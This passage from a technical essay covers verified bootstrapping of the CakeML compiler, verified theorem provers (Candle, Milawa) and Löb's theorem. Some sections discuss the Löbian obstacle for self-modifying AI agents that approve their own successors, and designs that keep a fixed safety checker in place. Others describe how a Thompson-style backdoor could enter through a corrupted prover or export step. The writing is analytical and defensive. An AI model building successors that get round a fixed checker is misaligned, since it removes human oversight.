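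- **HOL4.** Its kernel has about 1,000 lines. The kernel's source is only part of the matter, since an ML system had to turn it into a running program, and that program needs an operating system and a processor of its own.

HOL4 is written in ML, so if CakeML could compile it, the compiled HOL4 could verify CakeML, which would shorten the list of trusted components. But the ML that CakeML supports is not sufficient for HOL4, as *Metamath Zero* points out. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* is less accurate when it describes the existing arrangement as a successful bootstrap of the complete proof. CakeML's developers have built a smaller prover, Candle, that does run on CakeML, but it implements a variant of HOL Light and, when *Metamath Zero* appeared, could not handle much of the CakeML proof.

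### Where a Thompson-style attack could still enter

Thompson's backdoor spreads when an infected compiler binary builds the next compiler. In proof-grounded bootstrapping, HOL4 derives the compiler's bytes by inference instead of running a compiler binary to build them, so an infected copy of an earlier CakeML binary cannot pass the backdoor on. Kumar discusses what an attacker would have to target instead.

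The attacker could corrupt HOL4 so that it detects when it is evaluating the CakeML compiler and produces a false theorem, `compile(P) = B⁺`, where B⁺ contains the backdoor. This wouldn't require changing HOL4's source. HOL4 is compiled, so a corrupted ML compiler could insert the malicious code when it builds the kernel, just as Thompson's C compiler inserted code into `login`. If that ML compiler is self-hosting, it could also insert its own corruption into later versions of itself.

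Kumar thinks there may be a simpler attack. HOL4 could prove the correct theorem and then write different, malicious bytes to the file when a developer exports the result. Goerigk's problem recurs here, between the theorem and the exported file, but very little is left to check. The theorem contains the bytes themselves, so somebody only has to confirm that the file contains the same ones.

Unverified tools that handle the verified machine code could also alter it. The C compiler that built the 2014 start-up code took the machine code as part of its input, so it could have changed that code. An assembler or linker could change the later version, and so could the infected `strip` that Malka and colleagues tested, if someone ran it on the finished compiler.

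Kumar's main defence is to check the proofs independently. HOL4's proofs are sequences of simple inferences, and in principle other provers could replay them using OpenTheory, a format for exchanging proofs. An attacker would then have to corrupt several checkers. But he acknowledges that the proofs produced by evaluating the compiler are extremely large, and that exporting them would need better tools.

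An easier check covers part of the problem. `compile` is a mathematical function, so `compile(P)` has only one value. Two copies of HOL4, built with unrelated ML compilers and running on different machines, must therefore produce the same bytes if both work correctly and use the same definitions and settings. Comparing their output would be a kind of diverse double-compiling, with the advantage that differences between the ML compilers could not affect the expected result. It would expose a backdoor present in only one copy, including one that acts during export, but not an error in the logic or the kernel's source, which both copies share.

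### What a guarantee over many generations would say

So far the theorem covers a single generation, in which HOL4 produces B and B is a correct compiler. In *Iterated bootstrap theorem?* (February 2017), Yong Kiam asked the other CakeML developers whether they could prove a theorem about a k-fold bootstrap, in which the compiler would compile itself once inside the logic and then k − 1 more times outside it, as an ordinary program.

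The aim was to build the full optimising compiler in much less time. HOL4 could evaluate a simple, fast version, and the resulting binary could then build the full one. Myreen (2017) proposed a variant in which HOL4 would compile only a small interpreter for CakeML, which would then run the compiler outside the logic with the compiler's own program as input. The two-fold theorem, he explained, would state that running one external program produces another with the behaviour of the verified compiler. Kumar (2017) liked the idea if it offered a principled way to speed up the bootstrap, but noted that it would not shorten the translation step.

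Yong Kiam expected the theorem to have "some weird nested assumptions" about each run, and it is easy to see why. Let B₁ be the binary that HOL4 produces, and let each later binary be the output of the one before it when it compiles P. For three generations, the theorem would read roughly as follows:

```
If B₁ starts correctly on a machine that fits the model,
   and does not run out of memory,
then it prints a binary B₂ such that

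   if B₂ starts correctly on a machine that fits the model,
      and does not run out of memory,
   then it prints a binary B₃ such that

      if B₃ starts correctly on a machine that fits the model,
      then B₃ prints compile(x) for any input x,
      or stops early for lack of memory.
```

The conditions nest because B₂ exists only if the run of B₁ went well. The theorem would hold for any k, but each generation adds another run that has to go right, so people would have less reason to believe that all its conditions were met as k grew. A single hardware fault in the second run could corrupt every compiler produced from then on. Running out of memory is less dangerous, since the run stops with an error and the developers can try again with more memory.

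Theorem (1) covers every program, so it applies to P in the tenth generation as in the first, and ordinary induction would extend the result to any number of generations without a new axiom. But Tan and colleagues used their correctness theorem only once, to get from P to B. They explain that using it again would involve proving that the compiler's printed output, with its assembly wrapper, ends up in memory in the right form. They had not done this because the gain seemed small without a formal account of linking and loading.

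A k-fold theorem would also assume that the compiler stays the same, but real compilers change. If the developers write a new version, P′, and compile it with the verified binary B, Theorem (1) guarantees only that the result behaves like P′, including any mistakes P′ contains.

To know that the new version is correct, the developers have to prove theorem (1) again for the new function, `compile′`. They can reuse the proofs for every pass they haven't changed, which is one reason for having so many intermediate languages. Once they have the new theorem, they can also evaluate `compile′` inside HOL4 to produce the new binary without using B. Each version of CakeML built this way is a first generation, produced without any earlier CakeML binary and subject to a short list of conditions.

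People construct the proof that a new version of the compiler is correct, and HOL4 checks it, both without relying on the old compiler. HOL4's logic stays the same from one version of the compiler to the next.

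## Löb's theorem and why compiler verification does not meet it

HOL4 checks the proof for every version of the CakeML compiler, and all these proofs rely on higher-order logic (HOL) being sound. If HOL is consistent, HOL4 cannot also prove that HOL is sound, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem. The same theorems obstruct an agent that wants to prove a successor safe before building it. CakeML's developers were still able to prove their compiler correct for every program it will ever compile.

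### What a consistent system cannot prove about itself

Let T be a formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules for which a computer can check whether a text is a proof. Suppose T includes ordinary arithmetic, as HOL does. Gödel showed how to encode texts as numbers, so T can express statements about proofs, including its own. Logicians write □A for the sentence "T proves A" and ⊥ for a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1.

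T is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, and T can express its own consistency as "not □⊥". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove this sentence.

A reflection principle is a statement of the form □A → A, or "if T proves A, then A is true". T is sound if this holds for every sentence A. Consistency is the special case where A is ⊥, because "□⊥ → ⊥" means the same as "not □⊥". Löb's theorem, from 1955, covers all the other cases too:

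> If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

For example, nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself. This is surprising because the conditional is a much weaker statement than the conjecture. T therefore has the reflection principle only for sentences it can prove anyway, where the principle is no help.

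T cannot prove its own soundness, but that is not evidence that T is unsound. People may still have excellent reasons to believe that T proves only truths.

### Deriving the theorem

The derivation uses three facts about □, which hold for any sentences A and B:

- **D1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A. Given a proof of A, T can confirm by calculation that it is one.
- **D2.** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Anyone who has a proof of A → B and a proof of A can join them to get a proof of B.
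- **D3.** T proves □A → □□A. This is the reasoning behind D1, carried out inside T.

It also needs a self-referential sentence, which we can construct by a technique closely related to the quine in Thompson's lecture. For any A, the technique gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → A. L amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then A".

Now suppose that T proves □A → A. Then T proves each of the following lines:

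```
 1.  □A → A                      assumption
 2.  L ↔ (□L → A)                choice of L
 3.  □(L → (□L → A))             from 2, by D1
 4.  □L → □(□L → A)              from 3, by D2
 5.  □(□L → A) → (□□L → □A)      D2
 6.  □L → □□L                    D3
 7.  □L → □A                     from 4, 5 and 6
 8.  □L → A                      from 7 and 1
 9.  L                           from 8 and 2
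10.  □L                          from 9, by D1
11.  A                           from 8 and 10
```

Lines 2 to 7 hold for any A and show only that if L is provable, so is A. Line 8 uses the assumption to get from "A is provable" to "A". Line 8 is equivalent to L, so T has proved L, and A follows.

If A is ⊥, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A system that proves its own consistency proves □⊥ → ⊥, so by the steps above it also proves ⊥.

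### An agent that builds an agent like itself

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled self-modification with agents that approve the construction of other agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals. The most straightforward formalisation ran into a difficulty they named the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose an agent takes an action a only after finding a proof in T of Safe(a), a formal statement that a is safe. One available action is to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The agent must first prove that building it is safe, and the natural argument is short:

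1. The successor takes an action a only if T proves Safe(a).
2. If T proves Safe(a), then a is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes is safe.

The agent can establish line 1 by examining the successor's code. Line 2 is the reflection principle for Safe(a). By Löb's theorem, T can prove it for a particular action only if T can already prove that the action is safe. The agent would therefore have to prove each of the successor's possible actions safe before building it, and would gain little by delegating.

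Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, find the same faulty step in the suggester-verifier design. In this design, untrusted code proposes an action with a proof, and a small trusted checker either accepts the proposal or falls back on a default action.

The argument fails even for an action that the agent knows to be dangerous. Suppose T proves that action d is unsafe, and the agent wants to show that its successor will never take d. By line 1, it would be enough to prove that T does not prove Safe(d). But an inconsistent system proves every sentence, so this proof would also show that T is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem rules out such a proof. If the successor's code contained a fixed rule against d, however, the agent could prove from the code that the successor never takes d, without considering what T can prove.

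The Löbian obstacle arises when a successor works just as the agent does, and it prevents the agent from using the most obvious reason for approving that successor. This is a different problem from the fact that no gate can judge every possible update correctly, which an agent can live with by rejecting any update it finds hard to analyse.

Limiting the length of proofs, as real agents must, does not help much either. If the successor considers only proofs up to some fixed length, T can prove that those proofs are reliable by going through every text of that length, but then the agent has done all the successor's searching in advance. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed, so a resource limit does not by itself remove the obstacle. Critch applied the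 theorem to programs that read each other's source code and cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they can prove that the other will cooperate.

### What the CakeML theorem claims instead

CakeML's correctness theorem also covers outputs that nobody has seen. Leaving out the condition about memory, we can compare it with the agent's argument, where p is any well-typed program:

```
agent:     successor takes a   →   T proves Safe(a)   →   a is safe
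compiler:  compile(p) = b      →   b behaves like p
```

The compiler's line has no middle step, because `compile` never searches for a proof that b is correct. It applies a fixed series of translations that the developers have already proved correct. The compiler's correctness theorem refers to a function and to two definitions of what programs do, one for CakeML and one for machine code. It does not mention provability in HOL, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

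Limits on what programs can decide about other programs do not prevent compiler verification either. CakeML's 2014 read-eval-print loop (REPL) has to behave correctly when a user enters a program that runs forever, although no algorithm can always recognise such programs. Kumar and colleagues described the loop in HOL by a function that returns "Diverge" whenever the user's program never stops. No computer could calculate this function, but they could still define it in HOL and prove theorems about it. The machine code only has to keep running an endless program, without recognising that it is endless.

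CakeML's developers proved several results that they call soundness theorems. One of these, that well-typed programs never fail, has the form of a reflection principle because it goes from "the rules allow us to derive this" to "this is true". HOL can prove it because the rules are those of the type system, which is far weaker than HOL. Löb's theorem restricts what a system can prove about its own soundness, but does not prevent it from proving weaker systems sound.

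CakeML's register allocation has the same structure as a suggester-verifier, since untrusted code proposes an allocation and a verified check accepts or rejects it. Löb's theorem poses no obstacle here, because the check is a fixed test and HOL proves that every allocation that passes it is valid. If the compiler instead accepted any allocation that came with an HOL proof of its validity, the developers would face the same problem as the agent, because to prove the compiler correct they would need to know that whatever HOL proves about allocations is true.

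### Whether it matters that HOL4 is outside the compiler

People often explain the success of compiler verification by pointing out that HOL4 is outside the compiler. The reasoning takes place in HOL, the meta-logic, and is only about the compiler. On this view, Gödel's and Löb's theorems restrict systems that reason about themselves, so they don't restrict an external proof.

This explanation combines two features of the CakeML project. The developers prove a claim about behaviour, and they use a certifier that stays outside the chain of compilers and is not replaced by any new compiler. We can test how much each feature contributes by imagining a case with only one.

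Suppose CakeML could compile HOL4, which it currently cannot. HOL4 could then try to prove that its own binary accepts only proofs that follow HOL's rules. HOL would be reasoning about an implementation of itself, without an external logic. Löb's theorem would not prevent this, because the claim is only about which proofs the binary accepts, not whether the sentences they prove are true.

One copy of HOL4 cannot prove that everything a second copy proves is true, even if the two run on separate machines, because both use the same logic. A stronger logic could prove HOL sound, but it could not prove its own soundness.

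An external certifier is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding Löb's theorem. What matters is whether anyone needs a soundness claim and, if so, which logic has to prove it:

| What people certify | Logic of the proof | What the proof shows about behaviour | Soundness claim needed to rely on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler | HOL | Its binaries behave as their sources specify | None about the compiler's output |
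| A proof checker for HOL | HOL | It accepts only proofs that follow HOL's rules | "What HOL proves is true", which HOL cannot prove |
| A proof checker for HOL | A stronger logic | It accepts only proofs that follow HOL's rules | "What HOL proves is true", which the stronger logic can prove if people assume its extra axioms |

In all three rows, people still have to assume that the logic of the proof is itself sound.

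Proving a claim about behaviour lets CakeML's developers cover infinitely many outputs without adding an axiom to HOL. But they must define correct behaviour in advance and understand the algorithm well enough to prove things about it. Both requirements are harder to meet for AI systems. In 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein considered proofs about AI premature because it was still unclear what behaviour to prove.

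A different benefit of keeping the certifier outside the chain is that HOL never has to prove the reflection principle, which is the step from "HOL proves this" to "this is true". The developers take that step themselves, outside HOL, when they start using a new compiler because HOL4 has proved it correct. They can do the same for every later version. But they must assume throughout that HOL4 is sound, and a flaw in its logic or kernel could undermine the certificates of every generation at once. The procedure also cannot justify replacing HOL4. A proof in HOL that a new prover follows HOL's rules would leave the developers in the second row of the table.

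### Whether a fixed certifier only postpones the problem

One objection is that people must still take HOL's soundness on trust or, if they prove it in a stronger logic, take that logic on trust instead. This may be acceptable for a compiler, because people write the new source and construct the proof for each version. It looks less satisfactory for an AI system that designs its own successors, which then design more.

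Suppose someone wants to show in advance that the thousandth system in such a line will be safe. Program verification normally starts from an existing program. For example, it might show that a counter goes down on every pass through a loop, so the loop must end. But the thousandth program does not exist yet, and its design may rest on ideas that nobody has had. The most promising general argument is that every system in the line builds only successors it has proved safe. Turning this argument into a proof in T requires showing in T that what those systems prove in T is true, so Löb's theorem applies again.

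Many successors need neither a stronger logic nor a new checker. Between 2014 and 2019, CakeML's developers replaced nearly the whole compiler and added support for several kinds of processor. HOL was strong enough for all the proofs. Users of LCF-style provers can likewise improve the proof-search code as much as they like without changing the kernel.

An agent could use a similar arrangement, in which every action must pass one fixed checker while the code that proposes actions keeps improving. If T is sound and the checker works correctly, every action will be safe, however many versions the agent goes through. "Safe" would have to include leaving the checker in place, but that is a claim about behaviour, which T may be able to prove.

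The reply works only if someone outside the system lets it replace the code that proposes actions without first proving that the replacement is safe. If the checker required a proof for the replacement, as it does for other actions, the natural proof would be that every later action must pass the checker and that whatever the checker accepts is safe. The obstacle would then return, even with the same logic and checker. The designers can permit the replacement without such a proof because they are willing to assume that T is sound.

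For compilers, the reply seems to me entirely adequate, because no version of CakeML has needed to replace its certifier.

For agents, it holds for as long as the fixed logic can express and prove the safety claims that matter, and nobody knows how long that would be.

### Changing the logic

Some researchers have looked for a logic in which a system can endorse its own reasoning. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* starts with a machine M that builds an assistant to prove theorems in M's own system. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, M can conclude only that A is provable. To act on A, M has to check the proof line by line, although it can already infer that the proof will pass.

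A simple remedy is to let M act on □A whenever it may act on A, but Weaver shows this does not cover every case. M might prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either half. It might also prove that each of A(0), A(1), A(2), ... is provable, without being able to prove that A(n) holds for every n.

His solution adds a new predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The system has an axiom that if A, then A is assertible, but no axiom for the converse. It also does not assume that every statement involving the new predicate is either true or has a true negation. The enlarged system can then prove that all its theorems are assertible, and that its consistency is too. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system still cannot infer A from "A is provable". Instead, the agent's program has a rule that lets the agent act on "A is assertible"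 wherever it could act on A.

Weaver also proved that if the original axioms are true statements of arithmetic, the enlarged system never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that one is assertible. This guarantee still assumes that the original system is sound. The step from "justified" to "true" is now part of the agent's rules for action rather than the logic, so the agent's designers have to vouch for it, much as CakeML's developers do when they use a compiler that HOL4 has certified.

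Weaver finds it much harder to justify a second agent that acts on its own. He suggests letting the second agent prove theorems but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. He also constructs an endless series of acting agents, each with one fewer layer of "assertible" in its standard for action than its predecessor. The number of layers must decrease forever without reaching zero, which is impossible for an ordinary whole number, and he accepts that the resulting system is nonstandard.

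*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) changes a different part of the derivation. Logicians often model agents with axioms about knowledge, writing K(A) for "the agent knows A". These axioms often include the truth axiom, K(A) → A, and positive introspection, K(A) → K(K(A)), which corresponds to D3. If the agent can also reason about self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows for K. The truth axiom satisfies the theorem's assumption for every sentence, so the agent "knows" everything, including falsehoods.

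Ahrenbach proposes two logics that drop positive introspection for both knowledge and belief, so an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. This blocks the derivation at line 6. In one logic, the agent believes A only if it does not believe that it fails to know A. The other has the weaker condition that the agent does not know that it fails to know A.

These logics do not help an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of a system like T. For such an agent, D3 is a fact about proofs that it cannot choose to drop. The logics also keep the truth axiom for knowledge, along with the rule that the agent knows every theorem, and those two are already enough to cause a contradiction. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know D":

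```
1.  K(D) → D          truth axiom
2.  D → not K(D)      choice of D
3.  not K(D)          from 1 and 2
4.  D                 from 3, by the choice of D
5.  K(D)              the agent knows every theorem
```

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, and no step uses positive introspection. Logicians call this the knower paradox. Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem does not follow from his axioms. But his axioms for knowledge are still inconsistent once sentences like D are available, and he insists that agents should be able to reason about such sentences. His axioms for belief avoid this particular contradiction because they lack a truth axiom.

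Another possibility is to stop requiring proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and sketches results for agents that maximise expected value. In one result, an agent that settles its entire policy in advance never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, provided outcomes depend only on its outward behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that makes every decision at once never has to rely on its later self.

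They also consider an agent that decides separately in each situation. Their simplest proof for such an agent assumes that its decisions never work against one another. They concede that the agent then trusts itself only because of a bold assumption that its decisions are good, and they look for narrower assumptions to replace it.

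## Theorem provers that verify theorem provers

The guarantee for CakeML depends on HOL4, the prover that checked its proofs, and nobody has verified HOL4 itself. But since 2006 researchers have verified several other provers, two of them down to machine code.

Provers have bugs. Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, recalls two in earlier versions of HOL. The logic allowed some definitions that it should have forbidden, and the code failed to rename variables when it needed to. He also mentions an announcement that a prover had solved an open problem, but people later traced the result to a bug in the prover.

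### Proving a weaker copy of the logic consistent

Harrison wanted to know whether HOL Light's logic was correct and whether its kernel, about 400 lines of OCaml, implemented that logic. He used HOL Light itself for the proofs, simply because he knew it best. Gödel's second theorem meant he could not expect to prove HOL consistent in HOL, so he proved two similar results:

```
HOL              proves   "HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent"
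HOL + axiom I    proves   "HOL is consistent"
```

HOL has a basic type of "individuals", and its axiom of infinity ensures that there are infinitely many of them. Under the axiom, some function from individuals to individuals gives different outputs for different inputs but does not output every individual. Adding 1 is such a function on the natural numbers, since it never produces 0.

Without the axiom of infinity, HOL needs only one individual. There are two truth values, and only finitely many functions from one finite set to another, so every type in this weaker system is finite. Full HOL has an infinite set that can contain all these finite ones. We can therefore use full HOL to define a model of the weaker system, prove that everything provable in the system is true in the model, and conclude that no contradiction is provable in the system.

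With the axiom of infinity, the individuals can be the natural numbers. But the model then needs the set of all sets of numbers, the set of all sets of those, and so on without end. Each is larger than the last, and HOL cannot prove that any one set is big enough to hold them all. Harrison adds an axiom, I, that such a set exists. This is not controversial, because standard set theory already proves it. Nearly all of the proof is the same with or without the axiom of infinity.

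The result for the weaker logic is still useful. Harrison points out that nearly all the implementation bugs in HOL provers involved renaming variables. Those bugs lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so the weaker result would catch them.

In HOL, for example, two variables with the same name but different types are different variables. A function might take a truth value called x, ignore it, and return another variable, also called x, of an unspecified type α. If a user then replaces α with the type of truth values, a naive substitution will make the two variables identical, and the function will return its argument instead. HOL Light prevents this with a complicated procedure that had worried Harrison, and he proved his model of it correct.

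Harrison left out the rules for making definitions and modelled only part of how OCaml behaves. He knew of one resulting gap. At the time, a program could change an OCaml string in place, and HOL Light stored the names of constants as strings. A program could in principle prove a theorem about one constant and then overwrite the name, leaving a "theorem" about another constant that nobody had proved. Strings in his model never change, so his proof could not reveal this.

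### How much a copy of HOL can certify

*HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) shows more exactly where the stronger assumption becomes necessary. It uses Isabelle/HOL, another prover for higher-order logic, to study a simplified version of the logic and compare two ways of adding infinity to it.

One way to require infinitely many individuals is to add an endless list of sentences: "there is at least 1 individual", "there are at least 2 individuals", and so on. Any proof of a contradiction would be finite, so it could use only finitely many of them. If the largest number it used were 1,000, a model with 1,000 individuals would make all the sentences in the proof true, so the contradiction could not follow. Isabelle/HOL can therefore prove the logic consistent with the whole list.

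The other way is to add the single axiom that some function never repeats a result but misses an individual. No finite model satisfies this axiom, and Benzmüller and Kirchner had to assume a large universe of sets to prove it consistent. They also showed that it implies every sentence on the list but does not follow from the list. The kind of model they use need not contain every possible function, and they found one with infinitely many individuals but no function of the required kind.

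The extra assumption is needed only to prove that the logic with the axiom is consistent. Plain Isabelle/HOL can prove without it that if this logic is consistent, then it has a model.

### Definitions, and sets as an assumption

Harrison's proof did not cover definitions, which people use constantly in real provers. Each definition adds an axiom about the new constant or type, so a faulty rule for definitions could introduce a contradiction. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, 2016) gives a proof in HOL4 that does cover definitions.

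They showed that any model of a theory can be extended to a model of the theory with a new definition added. To introduce constants with some property, for instance, the user must first prove that certain existing terms have that property. The extended model gives the new constants the values of those terms, so the new axiom is true. By induction, the same holds for any number of definitions.

They also treated set theory differently. Instead of adding an axiom to HOL4, they wrote their assumptions into the theorem. Leaving out details, the result has this form:

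> Suppose a membership relation satisfies the basic axioms of set theory, and some set has infinitely many members. Then HOL, with any definitions its rules allow, is consistent.

The advantage is that HOL4's own logic stays as it was, and anyone who reads the theorem can see what it assumes.

The assumption is easy to satisfy without the part about an infinite set. Kumar and colleagues treat each natural number as a set and say that n is a member of m if bit n of m, counting from zero, is 1. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its members are 0 and 2. This relation satisfies the basic axioms, which is enough to prove that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent. But every number has finitely many 1 bits, so none of these sets is infinite. Kumar and colleagues know they cannot construct a relation in HOL that satisfies both parts of the assumption.

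The work also uncovered several errors in a formal description of HOL's semantics. The developers of another prover, ProofPower, had written the description but had not proved anything about it. The errors have since been fixed.

Kumar and colleagues then wrote a kernel as functions in HOL, closely following HOL Light's OCaml code. One of these functions, ASSUME, takes a term, checks that it is a statement and not, say, a number, and returns the theorem "if this term is true, then it is true". They proved that each function, given valid inputs, can produce only theorems that follow from HOL's rules. The tool that had translated the CakeML compiler then turned these functions into CakeML programs and produced a proof that the programs behave the same way as the functions.

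### Candle

Verifying the kernel of an LCF-style prover does not verify the whole prover, because users write their own code while the prover is running, and that code shares memory with the kernel. In 2011, after a talk about a verified system for running another prover, Milawa, the researcher Freek Wiedijk asked, "Can you do the same for HOL Light, please?" *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) describes how Abrahamsson and other CakeML developers eventually did this by building Candle, a copy of HOL Light that runs on CakeML.

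They first had to decide what a theorem about Candle's machine code should say. It could not say that everything on the screen is true, because a user can make the program print any text, including "0 = 1". Candle therefore has a separate output channel that only the kernel can use. What the kernel prints there is hard to read but unambiguous, and it includes the definitions and axioms on which the theorem depends. In simplified form, Candle's correctness theorem is:

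> If Candle's machine code starts correctly on a machine that fits the model, everything it prints on the kernel's channel follows from the rules of HOL.

The program, like the CakeML compiler, may stop early if it runs out of memory. Whatever follows from the rules is true in every model of the printed definitions and axioms, by the earlier soundness proof.

To prove this, the developers had to show that the LCF design works. LCF-style provers usually rely on their programming language's type system to stop users from forging theorems. Candle also inspects the user's code before running it, and rejects any code that tries to construct a theorem directly or use the kernel's channel. The developers then proved that if every theorem in memory is genuine at the start, this stays true however long the program runs. It stays true because ordinary code only moves theorems around, and only the kernel's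 functions, which were already verified, can make new ones.

Much of the program did not need such a detailed proof. The loop that reads and runs the user's commands only has to avoid crashing in ways that CakeML's semantics does not cover. If it misreads a command, the user may get an unwanted theorem, but not a false one.

In 2022, Candle could run most of HOL Light's startup files and many of the files in HOL Light's library and collection of well-known theorems. Most of the necessary changes were small and came from differences between OCaml and CakeML. Candle could not yet replace HOL Light in everyday use because the rest of the basic library still had to be converted. Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025) published an extended account, *Candle*, with the same end-to-end result, but CakeML now lists the prover among its less active projects.

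Candle's users still have to trust HOL4 and the machine model, as users of the compiler do. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* says that users of the project's verified checkers must also trust the definition of the logic, and this applies to Candle too.

### Adding speed without adding strength

Proving the kernel correct also let Candle's developers enlarge it. When a HOL prover calculates by inference, even adding two numbers takes many steps, because HOL represents a number as a chain of binary digits. People accept this because a built-in calculator would add code to the kernel that they would have to inspect and trust.

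Abrahamsson and Myreen added a calculator to Candle. It converts a HOL expression into a form that is quick to evaluate, evaluates it with CakeML's ordinary arithmetic, and returns a theorem that the expression equals the result. They proved that this theorem could always have been derived with the old rules, so the calculator doesn't let Candle prove anything new. It only removes the need to build the long derivation.

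The difference in speed is enormous:

| Task | Candle | HOL4 | HOL Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial of 2,048 | 0.011 s | 684.7 s | 86.1 s |
| All primes up to 2,048 | 0.009 s | 24.2 s | 83.4 s |
| Reversing a list of 2,048 numbers 1,000 times | 0.1 s | 9.5 s | 4,203 s |

These times are only for calculation, so they do not mean that Candle is thousands of times faster at proving theorems in general.

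Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs*, later added the same function to HOL4's kernel with minor changes. This made evaluating the CakeML compiler's back end inside HOL4, the slow step in bootstrapping the compiler, about ten times faster. Work on a prover built with CakeML has therefore helped the prover that verifies CakeML. But HOL4 itself is unverified, so people who rely on it now have more kernel code to trust, although the proof for Candle is a good reason to believe that the design is sound.

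### Milawa, a prover that approves its own replacements

For Candle, people used HOL4 to prove the new kernel function safe. Milawa, a prover that Jared Davis built for his doctorate, can check such a proof itself and then start using the new code. It is therefore the closest precedent here for a system that approves a chain of its own successors.

Milawa's logic is much simpler than HOL. Abrahamsson describes it as a fragment of first-order logic without quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists") but with recursive functions, similar to the logic of ACL2. A proof is a piece of data, and a proof checker is a function that takes this data and returns true or false. Since Milawa is designed for reasoning about functions, it can also reason about proof checkers.

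Davis wrote eleven of them, called Level 1 to Level 11. Level 1 accepts only the most basic steps. Suppose, for instance, that someone has proved "A or B" and wants "B or A". One of the basic rules, called cut, goes from "A or B" and "not A, or C" to "B or C". So a Level 1 proof could look like this:

```
1.  A or B            already proved
2.  not A, or A       basic axiom
3.  B or A            from 1 and 2, by cut (with A for C)
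```

A higher level can accept the swap as a single step. Later levels add larger steps, such as splitting a problem into cases or replacing terms with equal terms. Level 11 resembles a simplified ACL2. Proofs become shorter and quicker to check at each level.

Before Milawa starts using Level n, it has to check a proof of the following claim, which Davis calls fidelity:

> If Level n accepts a proof of a formula, then there is a proof of the same formula that Level 1 accepts.

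The three lines above are the main part of the argument for the swap, since they show how to expand the new step into old ones. The argument for a whole proof is by induction on its steps.

Milawa's Level 1 checks the proof that Level 2 is faithful, Level 2 checks the proof for Level 3, and so on up to Level 11. Davis used Level 11's automation to find the proofs before anyone had reason to trust it. This was safe because the lower levels checked everything it produced.

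Going one level at a time also keeps the proofs to a manageable size. Suppose, for illustration, that each level makes proofs three times shorter. If the fidelity proof for Level 11 took one gigabyte at Level 10, it would take 3⁹, or almost 20,000, gigabytes at Level 1. The real proofs were still large. Myreen and Davis built a verified Lisp system called Jitawa to run Milawa, and reported in 2011 that it could complete a 4-gigabyte Milawa proof effort.

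### Why Milawa does not need to prove itself sound

Fidelity looks a little like the reflection principle that caused trouble for the self-modifying agent, but it makes a weaker claim:

```
reflection:   Level 1 can prove φ   →   φ is true
fidelity:     Level 2 accepts φ     →   Level 1 can prove φ
```

Both sides of the second line are about proofs, not about whether the formulas are true. Löb's theorem limits which statements of the first kind a system can prove, so it does not prevent Milawa from proving the second.

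Milawa's designers still have to assume that Level 1 never proves that a proof exists when it does not. If it did, then even if it were consistent, it might "prove" that a bad checker is faithful, and Milawa would start using that checker. The designers can make this assumption if they believe that Level 1 is sound. As with CakeML, they make it outside the system, when they decide to let the system replace its checker.

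One such assumption is enough for the whole chain. If Level 1 is sound, its proof about Level 2 is correct, so Level 2 accepts only formulas that Level 1 can prove. Level 2 accepts the claim that Level 3 is faithful, so that claim is also true, and the same reasoning continues up to Level 11. Level 11 is therefore as sound as Level 1, although the computer still has to run each checker correctly.

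Davis and Myreen proved in HOL4 that the logic of the theorem prover Milawa is sound and that its machine code, running on Jitawa, prints only true theorems. Kumar and colleagues note that Milawa's logic is weak enough for HOL to prove it sound without any extra assumption about sets.

Abrahamsson knows of no LCF-style prover that can replace its own checker in this way. But Davis, not Milawa, designed the successors, choosing what each level should do and guiding the search for the proofs. Milawa is good evidence that a system can safely accept a more efficient replacement when someone supplies a suitable proof, but we can learn little from it about how hard such proofs would be to find for a system whose design nobody fully understands.

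### Why a prover's verdict on itself is weak evidence

A prover can't settle the question by checking a proof of its own correctness. Mario Carneiro, who designed the proof checker Metamath Zero, points out in *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* that a prover with a bug might accept a false proof that it has no bugs.

An infected compiler passes the bootstrap test as easily as a clean one. Kumar and colleagues point out that replaying their proof in the prover it describes has the same weakness, because a faulty prover could also accept the proof. They would still find a successful replay reassuring, alongside other evidence such as short, readable code.

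Harrison thought it unlikely that an accidental bug in HOL Light, never noticed anywhere else, would happen to affect the consistency proof. He added that HOL Light could export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, whose code is quite different and so unlikely to have the same bug. Both are good arguments about accidental bugs, but only the second helps against an attacker, who could design a bug to affect exactly that proof.

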